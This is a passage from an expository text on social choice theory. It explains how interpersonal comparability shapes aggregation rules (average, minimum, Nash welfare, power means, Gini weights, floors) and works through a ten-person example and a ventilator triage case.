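The minimum and median objectives both require satisfaction levels to be comparable between people. To choose C over A by the minimum, the group must know that a majority member with 2 points under A is worse off than anyone with 3 under C, but it doesn't need to know how much worse off. The median requires comparable levels because finding it means putting everyone's scores in order. Majority judgment assumes that words such as "Good" mean the same to all voters, which Laslier says can seem dubious and unverifiable.

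Nash welfare, which multiplies the scores, needs neither kind of comparison, but it does need a meaningful zero for each person, such as their satisfaction if the group reaches no agreement.

### Changes that must not affect the choice

In 1970, Amartya Sen showed how to make these assumptions precise. If some feature of the scores carries no information, changing it must not affect the choice, just as switching from centimetres to inches doesn't affect which of two tables is longer. Formally, a change replaces each score uᵢ(x) with φᵢ(uᵢ(x)), where φᵢ is an increasing function. An objective is invariant to a class of changes if no change in that class alters its ranking of the options.

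| Objective | Changes that never affect the ranking | What must be comparable |
|---|---|---|
| Average | φᵢ(u) = au + bᵢ | Differences |
| Median and minimum | φᵢ(u) = φ(u), the same function for everybody | Levels |
| Nash welfare | φᵢ(u) = aᵢu | Nothing, but each person's zero is fixed |

Here a and aᵢ are positive, and numbers with a subscript i can differ from person to person. For the average, the change multiplies every option's total by a and adds the same constant, b₁ + … + bₙ. For the median and the minimum, applying the same increasing function to everyone's scores keeps the scores in the same order, so the option with the highest score in a given place stays the same. For Nash welfare, the change multiplies every option's product by the same factor, a₁ × … × aₙ.

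Other changes can alter the choice, as the ten-person example shows. Bold letters mark a different choice from the original one.

| Change to the scores | Average | Median | Minimum | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | B | C | A |
| Double the majority's scores | **B** | B | **A** | A |
| Add 5 to the minority's scores | A | B | **B** | **B** |
| Add 6 to two majority members' scores | A | **A** | C | A |
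| Replace every 10 with 7.4 | **B** | B | C | A |

Doubling the majority's scores raises the totals to 64 for A, 84 for B and 48 for C, so the average objective switches to B. The Nash products of A and C both grow 64-fold while B's stays at zero, so A still has the highest product.

Adding 5 to the minority's scores adds 20 to every total, so A still has the highest average. But the lowest scores are now 2 for A, 5 for B and 3 for C, so the minimum objective switches from C to B. Nash welfare also switches to B, whose scores no longer multiply to zero.

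Neither of these changes alters which option has the higher median, because the middle scores still belong to the majority when a whole bloc's scores change together. But adding 6 to the scores of just two majority members raises both of A's middle scores to 8, above B's 7. The last change applies the same increasing function to everybody's scores, so it cannot change which option has the higher median or minimum. But it shrinks the gap between 7 and 10, which lowers A's total to 41.6, just below B's 42.

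The zero in Nash welfare has to come from something real. If the majority's zero were their worst listed option, A, their scores would become 0 for A, 5 for B and 1 for C. A and B would then both have a product of zero, so C would win. d'Aspremont and Gevers proved that, when each person has a separate unit, a common zero that the group may place anywhere provides no more information than no comparison at all. This is because shifting everyone's zero together and then rescaling each person separately shifts their zeros by different amounts.

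Invariance conditions can force a rule to ignore real changes in well-being along with changes of unit. The majority's scores might double because they have started using a scale from 0 to 20, or because they have come to care twice as much. The numbers are identical in both cases, so a rule that must ignore the first change must also ignore the second. The philosopher Jacob Nebel tries to solve this problem with a framework that separates the two kinds of change.

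### How the available comparisons narrow the choice of rule

The comparisons a group can make also determine which rules it can use. D'Aspremont and Gevers considered groups that treat everyone alike, satisfy the Pareto condition and compare any two options using only people's scores for those two. They showed that if such a group can compare the sizes of different people's gains and losses, but not their levels of satisfaction, it must rank options by total score.

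We can see why by comparing an option that gives two people scores of 1 and 5 with one that gives them 3 and 3. The first person gets at least 1 either way and the second gets at least 3. Only differences matter, so we can subtract those amounts without affecting the ranking. This leaves 0 and 2 under the first option and 2 and 0 under the second. These are the same scores with the people swapped, so the options must tie. For larger groups, repeatedly sorting and subtracting reduces any two lists with equal totals to zeros. If one total is larger, that option ranks higher by the Pareto condition.

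Now suppose that the group can compare only levels. One option gives two people 1 and 4, and another gives them 2 and 3. Since only the order of the numbers matters, replacing 4 with 100 changes nothing. A rule that prefers 2 and 3 to 1 and 4 must also prefer 2 and 3 to 1 and 100, although the better-off person now loses 97 points instead of 1.

A rule based only on who is worse off than whom cannot weigh gains against losses. Roberts (2006) explains in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that such a rule must follow a single place in the sorted column of satisfaction levels, such as the lowest, the middle or the highest. Requiring the rule to give worse-off people at least as much weight as better-off people leaves only the lowest place. The absolute priority for the worst-off that Harsanyi and Arrow objected to therefore results from limited information. A group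 that knows only who is worse off cannot tell when a sacrifice for that person is too large.

The minimum objective does not require differences in satisfaction to be comparable between people. D'Aspremont and Gevers rejected this as an argument for leximin because they thought the savings in information were illusory once a planner can compare people at all.

If both levels and differences of satisfaction can be compared between people, the group can use more rules, including an average with a deduction for inequality. Roberts points out that even these rules are restricted, because the ranking must stay the same when the group multiplies all scores by one number and adds another. If scores of 10 and 10 are exactly as good as 8 and 14, they must also be exactly as good as 6 and 18, where each person is twice as far from 10. The group therefore cannot become more averse to inequality as the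 inequality grows. Adding up the square roots of scores avoids this restriction, but only if zero means the same thing for everyone.

A guaranteed minimum requires much less information, because the group must know only whether each option leaves each person above or below an acceptable level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related rule, familiar from poverty statistics, of choosing the option that leaves the fewest people below that level.

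Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, turn this theory into a procedure for engineers. In one example, a grid operator has to cut the output of some solar panels because the local lines cannot carry all the power. If the operator knows how much a lost unit harms each owner, it can minimise the total harm. If it can tell only which owners are harmed most, it can limit the largest harm. If it cannot compare harm between owners at all, it can maximise the product of their gains over a complete shutdown.

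This makes the operator's assumptions explicit, but the owners' costs may still be comparable even if they are unknown, a distinction Roberts stresses. When a comparison is meaningful but the information is missing, a planner can try to estimate that information instead of adopting a rule that doesn't need it.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow took the stricter view that interpersonal comparison of utilities "has no meaning". His impossibility theorem, published in 1951, shows what follows if a group has only its members' rankings of three or more options. Arrow wanted a method for combining these into a group ranking that meets four conditions:

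- It produces a complete and consistent ranking, whatever the individual rankings are.
- If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. This is independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- There is no dictator, a person whose preferences the group always follows.

No method meets all four conditions. Majority voting on each pair of options, for example, meets the last three but fails the first because it can produce Condorcet's cycle.

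Sen showed that Arrow's impossibility theorem still holds when scores replace rankings, if the scores cannot be compared between people. Under Arrow's independence condition, the group can use only each person's scores for A and B when it ranks those two options. Without a common scale, a person's 5-point gap between A and B could be rescaled to 500 or 0.05, so the two scores show only which option the person prefers. The size of a gap is meaningful only relative to another gap in the same person's scores, which requires a third option.

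A group can avoid Arrow's result by allowing comparisons of satisfaction between people. The average and minimum objectives both meet the four conditions once the scores are suitably comparable. The group can also relax independence and use other options as a reference for measuring satisfaction. The Borda count uses the number of options ranked between two others, and Nash welfare uses a benchmark outcome as the zero.

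Such rules bear on an old claim that social choice is impossible without interpersonal comparisons. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2020) concludes that the claim is false on a narrow reading but holds up on a broader one. That seems right, because the Borda count needs no comparisons as input but still lets some people's gains outweigh other people's losses when it ranks one option above another.

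### Range normalisation

Range normalisation uses each person's best and worst options as the measuring rod. It stretches or shrinks everybody's scores to run from 0 to 1:

vᵢ(x) = [uᵢ(x) − worst score of i] / [best score of i − worst score of i]

The minority's scores run from 0 to 10, so the formula divides them by 10. The majority's scores run from 2 to 7, so the formula subtracts 2 from each and divides the result by 5.

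| Option | Each of the 4 in the minority | Each of the 6 in the majority | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| B | 0 | 1 | **0.6** |
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.24 |

After normalisation, the minority no longer wins. Its members had twice as much at stake as the majority in the choice between A and B, but now everybody has exactly 1 point at stake. Doubling one bloc's scores or adding 5 to them now has no effect, because the formula cancels it out.

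Relative utilitarianism adds up scores normalised in this way, usually taking them from people's choices between gambles. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived it from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. They mainly relaxed independence, so that the group could respond to how strongly people prefer one option to another. They quote Arrow's observation that, if comparisons have to come from people's preferences alone, independence "must be violated". We can tell how strongly somebody prefers x to y only from how they compare both with other options.

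A simpler argument starts from Harsanyi's theorem, which leads to a weighted sum but does not settle the weights. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, add one condition. If two people have opposite and equally strong preferences between two prospects, and everyone else is indifferent, the group must be indifferent too. Karni and Weymark measure the strength of a preference by the change in a person's chance of getting their best outcome instead of their worst. If the first person gains d on this measure and the second loses d, indifference requires w₁d − w₂d = 0, so the weights are equal.

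Karni and Weymark acknowledge that their result depends mostly on the choice of measure. The measure treats people as having the same capacity for satisfaction, even if they do not. Karni and Weymark defend this as an ethical principle, following the economist Lionel Robbins, who argued in 1938 that equal capacity was a moral postulate and not a scientific finding.

In *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, Börgers and Choo (2017) show that a planner who uses this rule gives up some freedom to weight people differently. In their setting, the rate at which the planner trades one person's chances against another's may depend only on those two people's preferences. The planner therefore can't give someone extra weight for having unusual tastes, which might be a way to protect minorities. Under a further condition, the planner also can't give less weight to people whose tastes he or she considers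 bad.

### Lost stakes and the list of options

Normalising over the listed options can produce terrible decisions. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2023) discusses an example that Pearce published in 2021. Under option x, four children each get 1,001 toys and a fifth child dies of an illness. Under option y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth child is cured. With only these two options on the list, each child's favourite scores 1 and the other scores 0, so one extra toy counts as much as a life and x wins by 4 to 1.

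Peitler and Schlag show that the result changes if the scale also includes possible outcomes that are not currently available, such as the death of each of the other four children. Losing one toy then lowers a child's satisfaction by perhaps 0.001 of the range, so option y scores almost 5 and option x scores 4. They derive both versions from Arrow's framework: normalising over the available options follows from letting the group's ranking depend on what is available, while normalising over all possible options follows from relaxing independence.

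The narrower version also lets a losing option change the winner. Suppose the ten people add option D, worth 10 to four majority members and 0 to everybody else. For those four, the range grows from 5 points to 8, so their preference for B over A shrinks from 1 to 0.625. For the other two majority members, the range grows to 7 and the preference shrinks to about 0.71. B won before D was added, but now A wins with a normalised total of 4.57, against 4.5 for B, 4 for D and 2.56 for C.

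Removing options causes a different problem. When only two options are left, normalisation gives a 1 to each person's preferred option and a 0 to the other, unless the person is indifferent, so the choice becomes a majority vote. A group that normalises afresh for each pair can therefore produce Condorcet's cycle. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proves that the same can happen with any method that rescales scores separately for each decision using a statistic such as their range or variance.

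Using all possible options avoids these reversals, but somebody must decide what counts as possible. The economist Yves Sprumont studied a version in which the planner supplies the set of relevant options. Peitler and Schlag object that the planner could then justify nearly any decision by handpicking the set.

Even with an agreed set, there are other ways to put people on an equal footing besides using the range. Sen suggested setting everyone's worst option to 0 and making each person's scores add up to 1. *Statistical normalization methods* favours equalising the variance, a measure of how widely a person's scores spread around their mean, as the best way to give everyone an equal say. All three methods lead to B in the ten-person example, but they can give different results when some people's scores cluster near one end of their range.

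Whether to normalise depends on why the scores differ. Normalisation corrects an error if the minority's 10-point range reflects a habit of giving extreme scores, but it discards the main reason for choosing A if the minority really does have twice as much at stake. Normalisation is easier to defend in an election, where equal influence is part of the purpose, than in a decision about pain or medical treatment.

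### Do such comparisons have any meaning?

Doubts about comparing satisfaction between people are older than Arrow. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, quoted in Narens and Luce (1983), saw no way to compare the amount of feeling in one mind with that in another. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* points out that behaviour alone is not enough to show whether one person's preference is stronger than another's. For example, somebody who would always choose tea over coffee may care a great deal or hardly at all.

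If satisfaction is a private feeling, comparisons between people are hard to verify. If it means getting what one wants, the Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that people's best and worst outcomes might provide common points for comparison. This raises a problem of fairness, because people with cheap and expensive tastes, like those in Arrow's example, would count as equally well off when each gets their favourite. Comparing resources, or what people are able to do, avoids some of these difficulties, but then the group is no longer maximising satisfaction.

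In 1995, the philosopher Daniel Hausman used this problem to argue that well-being cannot consist in satisfying preferences. As Weintraub sets out the argument in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the only way to compare preferences is to give everybody's best option a 1 and worst option a 0, and this is unfair. Weintraub rejects the arguments that this is the only way, and adds that Hausman's reasoning, if sound, would also count against other plausible accounts of well-being. Rival methods, such as equalising the variance, are another reason to doubt that this is the only way.

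Harsanyi relied on his impartial observer to compare people's satisfaction. This requires different observers to make the same comparisons, an assumption that *Fair Utilitarianism* describes as much disputed.

*Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) proposes that society could set its weights using the trade-offs people make when they give something up to help somebody else, since people already compare their own interests with another person's when they do this. The weights would then reflect the members' own judgement instead of the planner's. However, a sacrifice for a friend may show affection more than a belief about how much the friend benefits.

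*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) defines scores as comparable when they can all be expressed in a common unit. On this account, the best-known ways of adding up people's preferences differ only in the unit they implicitly use. The paper shows that monetary measures of welfare can lack a common unit even when they use the same prices for everyone, and that adding them up can then select the wrong policy. A common unit makes the sum coherent but does not settle which unit is fair, and the choice between A and B in the ten-person example depends on which unit is fair.

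## Objectives between the average and the minimum

If scores are fully comparable, a group can look for a rule between the average and the minimum, one that gives worse-off people extra weight without letting a tiny gain for one of them outweigh large gains for everybody else. Many such rules exist, but Fleurbaey and Tungodden's theorem limits how well any of them can work.

### Fleurbaey and Tungodden's dilemma

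In *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010), Fleurbaey and Tungodden ask whether tiny gains for enough well-off people can justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst-off person. They prove that anyone who answers no, and accepts a condition about group size, must give full priority to the worst-off.

Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, prove a version with four conditions:

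- Priority: when the worst-off are very badly off and the best-off are very well off, any gain for a worst-off person justifies a small enough loss for each of the best-off, however many there are.
- Aggregation: in a large enough group, one person's loss is worth accepting if it is small enough and everybody else gains enough.
- Replication: replacing each person with the same number of identical people does not change how two options compare.
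- No cycles: if a first option is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the third is not better than the first. The same holds for longer chains.

No ranking meets all four conditions. Their example, rescaled here to run from 0 to 10, starts with 100 people at 0 and 400 at 10. Suppose the priority condition justifies raising one person from 0 to 0.15 even if this lowers each of the 400 by 0.05. The group does this once for each of the 100. Each step counts as an improvement, and at the end the 100 have 0.15 each and the 400 have 5 each.

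In a group of five, scores of (0, 10, 10, 10, 10) are better than (0.15, 5, 5, 5, 5) by the aggregation condition, because one person loses only 0.15 and the other four gain 5 each. Replacing each person with 100 identical people gives the 500 people again, so the starting point for the 500 must be better than their end point. But every step from the start to the end was an improvement, so the ranking contains a cycle.

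A compromise therefore has to give up at least one condition.

| Condition given up | Rules that give it up | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | The average and other power means | Enough tiny gains for well-off people outweigh a serious loss at the bottom |
| Aggregation | Leximin | A tiny gain at the bottom outweighs any losses higher up |
| Replication | Steeply falling rank weights | The choice can depend on the size of the group |
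| No cycles | Pairwise complaints | Options can beat each other in a circle |

The method of pairwise complaints comes from the philosophers Thomas Nagel and T. M. Scanlon. A person's complaint against an option is what they lose compared with the alternative, and losses at low scores count for more. The option whose largest complaint is smaller wins, regardless of how many people have complaints. This method can produce cycles. If complaints are differences between the square roots of scores, (0.4, 0.4, 6) beats (0.4, 0, 6.8), which beats (0, 0, 10), which beats the first option.

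Fleurbaey and colleagues consider the ban on cycles basic and find replication compelling. Replication seems easier for a group of friends to give up, since they never have to decide for a larger group made up of copies of themselves. It matters more to a government that wants to apply one rule to towns and to the whole country.

A stronger aggregation condition conflicts with priority even without replication. Under this condition, which Sakamoto (2025) considers in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, large gains for some fixed number of people, say 50, always outweigh one person's small loss. In a large enough group, the priority condition first justifies helping every badly-off person at a small cost to the rich. The aggregation condition then justifies taking those gains back in small steps, each of which benefits a different 50 rich people. With suitable numbers,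 everybody ends up worse off than at the start. The conflict disappears if the gainers must make up a fixed share of the group instead of a fixed number.

### Power means

A power mean lets a group set its concern for low scores with a single number, p:

power mean(x) = [(u₁(x)ᵖ + … + uₙ(x)ᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

The power mean of the group's scores, with exponent p, is the ordinary mean when p = 1. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks options in the same order as Nash welfare. As p approaches negative infinity, it approaches the lowest score.

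| p | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **5.2** | 4.2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | **4.47** | 2.52 | 3 |
| 0 | **3.81** | 0 | 3 |
| −1 | 2.94 | 0 | **3** |
| Limit as p falls | 2 | 0 | **3** |

The choice switches from A to C near p = −0.9, and B does not win at any value of p.

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, use the same family but write it in terms of α = 1 − p, which measures aversion to inequality. Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, note that for small changes, a gain of one point for person i balances a loss of (uⱼ/uᵢ)^α points for a better-off person j.

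Under option A, the minority's score is five times the majority's. A small gain for a majority member therefore counts as much as an equal gain for a minority member if α = 0, five times as much if α = 1, and about 21 times as much if α = 1.9. Since C overtakes A at about α = 1.9, a group that uses a power mean to justify C must accept weighting the majority member's gain this heavily.

The exchange rate depends only on the ratio between two scores. It is the same between people at 0.2 and 1 as between people at 2 and 10, so the rule makes sense only if zero has a real meaning. Power means also fail the priority condition, because they add up transformed scores. With p = −1, it takes 55 people rising from 8 to 8.2 to outweigh one person's fall from 3 to 2, compared with six under the average objective. Lowering p increases the number needed but does not remove the problem. Power means have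 also inspired voting rules that need only rankings.

### Nash welfare

Under Nash welfare, the group chooses A, whose scores multiply to 640,000, while C's multiply to 59,049 and B's to zero.

Suppose the group finds another option, D (not the D of earlier examples), which is worth 5 to everyone. Its mean is 5, just below A's 5.2, so the group still chooses A under the average objective. But D's product is 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, so the group chooses D under Nash welfare. Compared with A, D gives each person in the majority 3 points less and each person in the minority 4 points more, which lowers the group's total by only 2 points, from 52 to 50. The group also chooses D under any power mean with p below about 0.86, so even a slight aversion to inequality is enough to change the choice from A to D.

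Nash welfare is a milder compromise than the minimum objective, and its cost has a lower limit. Bertsimas and colleagues showed in 2011 that, under the same assumptions as for the minimum objective, the price of fairness is at most

1 − (2√n − 1)/n

| People | Greatest loss under Nash welfare | Greatest loss under the minimum objective |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 11% |
| 5 | 31% | 44% |
| 10 | 47% | 67% |
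| 100 | 81% | 96% |

To see where the formula comes from, suppose nine people share a budget. Three of them each need a third of the budget to reach 10 points, and the other six each need all of it. Smaller amounts buy proportionally fewer points. The group reaches the highest total, 30 points, by giving each of the first three a third of the budget.

Under Nash welfare, a 1% rise in a person's score counts the same no matter whose score it is. That rise costs 1% of what the group already spends on that person, so the product of the scores is highest when the group spends the same amount on everyone. With a ninth of the budget spent on each person, the first three people get 3.33 points each and the other six get 1.11 each. The total is 16.7, a loss of 44%, which equals the bound for nine people. Maximizing the minimum would give everyone 1.43 points, for a total of 12.9 and a loss of 57%.

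*The tight bound for the price of fairness* (2024) notes that when everybody has the same highest attainable score and the number of people is a perfect square, some examples reach the bound exactly. For other numbers of people, the true worst case is slightly better than the bound. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* finds that this improvement is largest when the number of people is a product of two consecutive whole numbers, such as 2, 6 or 12.

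Nash welfare's main weakness is how it treats scores near zero. A person whose score is 0 has a veto, but one whose score is just above 0 may have hardly any protection. For example, an option that gives nine people 10 and one person 0 has a product of zero, so it ranks below an option that gives all ten people 0.1. If the tenth person's score rises from 0 to 0.01, the product becomes 10 million and the option moves from last place to first, ahead of even D.

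Setting each person's zero at what they would get without an agreement can carry an existing injustice into the result. If two people can share 10 points and would both get nothing without an agreement, Nash welfare gives them 5 each. If the first person would get 6 without an agreement and the second still nothing, they split the remaining 4 points equally and end up with 8 and 2. Chen and Hooker therefore object that even a rational bargain can be unfair when it starts from an unfair position.

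### Rank-weighted averages

Another kind of compromise sorts the scores under each option and gives lower places more weight. Economists call this a generalised Gini rule. With weights w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₙ that add up to 1,

value(x) = w₁s₁(x) + w₂s₂(x) + … + wₙsₙ(x)

The simplest version gives the mean a weight of 1 − λ and the minimum a weight of λ. The usual Gini weights fall by equal steps from the least satisfied person to the most satisfied. For ten people, they are proportional to 19, 17, 15 and so on down to 1. In the geometric version, each person has twice the weight of the next most satisfied person above them.

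| Weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | **5.2** | 4.2 | 3 |
| Half on the mean, half on the minimum | **3.6** | 2.1 | 3 |
| Gini | **3.28** | 2.52 | 3 |
| Geometric | 2.12 | 0.43 | **3** |

Option D has a value of 5 under any of these weights, so it would win in every row except the first.

The Gini version multiplies the mean by one minus the Gini coefficient, the standard measure of income inequality. The coefficient is 0 when everybody has the same and close to 1 when one person in a large group has everything. For A, the coefficient is 0.37, so the Gini version is 5.2 × 0.63, or about 3.28.

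The mixture of mean and minimum does little for people who tie for last place unless all of them gain. Six people have 2 points each under A. If five of them rose to 5, the minimum would stay at 2, so their gain would count only through the mean. Falling weights avoid this problem because they give extra weight to each of the lowest places.

Geometric weights meet the priority condition. For three people, the weights are 4, 2 and 1, so the worst-off person's weight is greater than everyone else's combined. This is true for a group of any size, so a gain for the worst-off person outweighs an equal loss for each of the others.

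The drawback of this weighting is that duplicating everyone in the group can change which option wins. Fleurbaey and colleagues compare scores of (5, 5) with (3, 10). The weighted totals, not divided by the sum of the weights, are 15 and 16, so the unequal option wins. With two copies of each person, the totals are 75 and 66, and the equal option wins.

Sakamoto points out a more serious problem in large populations. Even if each place has only about 1% less weight than the one below it, in a population of a million the places above the lowest thousand together have less than half of 1% of the lowest place's weight. The rule would then rank giving everybody 3 points above giving one person 2.9, another 999 people 3, and the remaining 999,000 people 10, which is very close to the minimum objective's worst failure.

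### Floors and shortfalls

Maximising the average subject to a floor is easy to explain, and experiments have found wide support for it, but a small change in the floor or in one member's score can change the group's choice. If D is unavailable, raising the floor from 2 to 2.01 switches the group from A to C. The same happens if the floor stays at 2 and one majority member's score for A falls to 1.99.

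A group also needs a rule for when no option meets the floor. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) describes one that uses the average if everyone is above the floor and the minimum otherwise. With a floor of 4, it selects C from options A, B and C. But the value still jumps at the floor. For two people and a floor of 2, scores of 2.01 and 9.99 have a value of 6, while scores of 2 and 10 have a value of 2.

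A group can soften the floor by adding up how far people fall below it. Fleurbaey and colleagues suggest choosing the option with the smallest total shortfall, giving larger shortfalls extra weight, and breaking ties with a weighted total of everybody's scores. The group can then weigh one person's loss below the floor against other people's gains below it, but no gain above the floor can justify a larger total shortfall. Lowering everybody else from 10 to the floor would therefore count as an improvement if it moved one person below the floor slightly closer to it.

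Sakamoto's version allows gains above the floor to count too:

value(x) = (1 − λ) × mean − λ × total shortfall below the floor

With λ = 0.2 and a floor of 3, A has a mean of 5.2 and a total shortfall of 6, so its value is 0.8 × 5.2 − 0.2 × 6 = 2.96. C has no shortfall, and its value is 2.4. C overtakes A when λ exceeds about 0.27. Small changes in scores now have only small effects, since the penalty grows gradually.

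This formula meets the priority condition because it combines a total with an average. Whatever the size of the group, the total shortfall falls by 1 if one person below the floor gains a point, and the mean falls by at most 0.1 if everybody else loses 0.1. With λ = 0.2, the gain raises the formula's value by at least 0.2 and the losses lower it by at most 0.08. Combining a total with an average also makes the formula violate replication, because doubling the group doubles the total shortfall but leaves the mean unchanged. Sakamoto therefore lets λ depend on the number of people.

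Large enough gains to others can outweigh this protection. Suppose the floor is 5 and λ is 0.2. In a very large group, giving one person 0 and everybody else 10 has a value of about 7, while giving everybody 5 has a value of 4, so the rule ranks the first option higher even though it leaves one person with 0. Sakamoto discusses a similar case and suggests limiting how much high scores can add to the average, but then large gains for people who are already well off count for almost nothing.

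### Gaps between people

Hooker and Williams (2011), in *Combining Equity and Utilitarianism in a Mathematical Programming Model*, change the criterion according to the gap between people. They had health care in mind, where improving one patient's condition a little further can require an extraordinary sacrifice from another. For two people, their rule is

value = 2 × lower score + Δ, if the gap is less than Δ

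value = total score, if the gap is Δ or more

The constant Δ in the first line makes the two formulas agree when the gap is exactly Δ, so there is no jump. For larger groups, the rule treats everybody within Δ of the lowest score as if they had the lowest score:

value = (n − 1)Δ + n × s₁ + the sum of (uᵢ − s₁ − Δ) over everybody more than Δ above s₁

When Δ = 0, this is the total. For A, it is 52 + 5Δ as long as Δ is at most 8, and for C it is 30 + 9Δ, so the choice switches from A to C when Δ passes 5.5. If D is available, it overtakes A when Δ passes 0.5.

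Chen and Hooker like that Δ is measured in points of satisfaction, but they find two problems. First, among people within Δ of the lowest score, only the lowest score matters. With Δ = 3, scores of (0, 3, 3) are no better than (0, 0, 0), although two people have three points more. Second, a transfer to a worse-off person can lower the value. With Δ still at 3, moving one point from the third person to the second changes (0, 2, 5) to (0, 3, 4) and lowers the value from 8 to 7.

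Chen and Hooker address this by working upwards one person at a time. They first maximise Hooker and Williams's formula to settle the lowest score. They then hold that score fixed and maximise a second formula, which gives extra weight to the second-lowest score. They continue until they reach somebody whose score is more than Δ above the lowest, and then maximise the total. They tested the method on health spending and on where to put emergency shelters, and the computation took at most 18 seconds for each value of Δ.

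Neither version gives special weight to somebody who is alone at the bottom. If one person has 2, nine people have 10 and Δ is 5, the formula reduces to the total score, so a point for the person at 2 counts the same as a point for anyone else. If the nine had 6 instead, everyone would be within Δ and only the lowest score would count. It seems strange for someone's claim to weaken as others move further ahead. The rule makes more sense if a large gap shows that helping the person takes a lot of resources, as it may in medicine, but we can't tell that from the scores alone.

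### Subtracting a penalty for spread

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, consider how to choose one response from an AI system for a large population. One of their objectives is the mean minus a multiple k of the standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from their mean:

value(x) = mean(x) − k × standard deviation(x)

The standard deviation is 3.92 for A and zero for C, so C overtakes A when k exceeds 0.56.

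Maximizing the mean minus k standard deviations can violate the Pareto condition. Suppose ten people each have 3 points, and then one rises to 10 while the others stay at 3. The mean rises from 3 to 3.7 and the standard deviation from 0 to 2.1. The objective changes from 3 to 3.7 − 2.1k, which is below 3 whenever k exceeds one third, so the group would then reject a change that gives one person 7 more points and leaves nobody worse off.

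If everyone in a group of n is equally satisfied and one person then gains, the mean minus k standard deviations falls whenever k is greater than 1/√(n − 1). In a group of 101, any k above 0.1 is enough, and in a very large population almost any penalty is. This happens because the standard deviation counts distance above the mean as well as below it. The Gini rule also accounts for spread but doesn't have this fault, because it gives even the highest place a positive weight. Under that rule, the same gain raises the value from 3 to 3.07.

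### Objectives that change in a crisis

All these rules either fix in advance how much priority the worst-off get or let it depend on people's relative positions. Echenique and colleagues let it depend on how well the group is doing overall. Their main example is triage, deciding which patients to treat first. Hospitals normally give priority to the sickest, but in an emergency many switch to saving as many people as possible. Under New York State's 2015 guidelines, ventilators in a flu pandemic would go to the patients whose lives they were most likely to save. When Hurricane Katrina cut off a New Orleans hospital in 2005, staff first evacuated the patients who could walk and left the critically ill until last.

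Suppose there is one ventilator and two patients. Without it, the weaker patient has a 10% chance of survival and the stronger patient has a 50% chance. The ventilator doubles either patient's chance.

| Who gets the ventilator | Weaker patient | Stronger patient | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger patient | 10% | 100% | **55%** | 10% |
| Weaker patient | 20% | 50% | 35% | **20%** |

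A simple policy that switches between the average and the minimum can contradict itself. For example, a planner might declare a crisis whenever overall welfare is below 40%, use the average in a crisis, and use the minimum otherwise. If the planner assumes a crisis, the stronger patient gets the ventilator. Welfare is then 55%, so there was no crisis and the planner should have used the minimum. If the planner assumes normal times, the weaker patient gets the ventilator. The minimum is then 20%, so there is a crisis. The same contradiction arises for any threshold between 20% and 55%.

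Echenique and colleagues remove it by changing the criterion gradually and requiring consistency. In a simple version, v is overall welfare on a scale from 0 to 1, and the minimum has a weight equal to v:

v = (1 − v) × mean + v × minimum

Welfare appears on both sides, because it determines the weight and the weight determines welfare. As v rises, the left side rises and the right side falls or stays level, so they meet at exactly one point. Solving for it gives

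v = mean / (1 + mean − minimum)

Giving the ventilator to the stronger patient has a value of 0.55/1.45, or about 0.38. Giving it to the weaker patient has a value of 0.35/1.15, or about 0.30, so the stronger patient gets it. The solution is consistent because, at a welfare level of 0.38, weighting the mean by 62% and the minimum by 38% gives 0.38 again.

The general theory replaces this mixture with sets of weights on people. The group values each option using whichever weights in the set give it the lowest value. A set containing only equal weights gives the average objective, and a set containing all possible weights gives the minimum objective. The set grows as welfare rises. The key condition is that if an unequal option is better than an equal one, it must still be better after everybody's scores shrink by the same proportion.

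In the ten-person example, the simple formula gives A a value of 3.94 on the original scale, so an option worth 4 to everyone would beat it. If a crisis halved every score, A would be worth 2.24 and the equal option 2, so the group would choose A. With a power mean, multiplying everyone's scores by the same number never changes the ranking.

Suppose a larger population has the same survival chances and there are enough ventilators for half the patients. Weaker patients then get priority as long as they make up less than 19% of the total. If there are only enough ventilators for one fifth of the patients, the threshold falls to 15%. Once weaker patients outnumber ventilators, some of them will go untreated under any allocation, so the lowest survival chance is always 10% and the stronger patients get priority.

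However, a switch in what hospitals do is weak evidence that their objective has changed, because a fixed mixture with 60% of the weight on the mean and 40% on the minimum also produces one. With ventilators for half the patients, this mixture favours weaker patients until they exceed about 17% of the total, because helping all of them would then mean losing too many lives. Under welfare-dependent weights, unlike the fixed mixture, the threshold falls as the supply of ventilators falls, even while there are still enough for every weaker patient.

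In other cases, people seem to care more about the worst-off when times are bad. During the Asian financial crisis of 1997, Indonesia directed scholarships to the poorest pupils and grants to schools in the poorest districts. In another example from Echenique and colleagues, it may be better for two people to earn $50,000 each than for one to earn $95,000 and the other $25,000, because then nobody is close to poverty. If all the incomes double, the unequal option may be better, since even the poorer person earns $50,000. For such cases, their theory lets the set of weights shrink as welfare rises, so the group moves from the minimum towards the average. The rule that uses the minimum up to a floor and the average above it is an extreme version of this.

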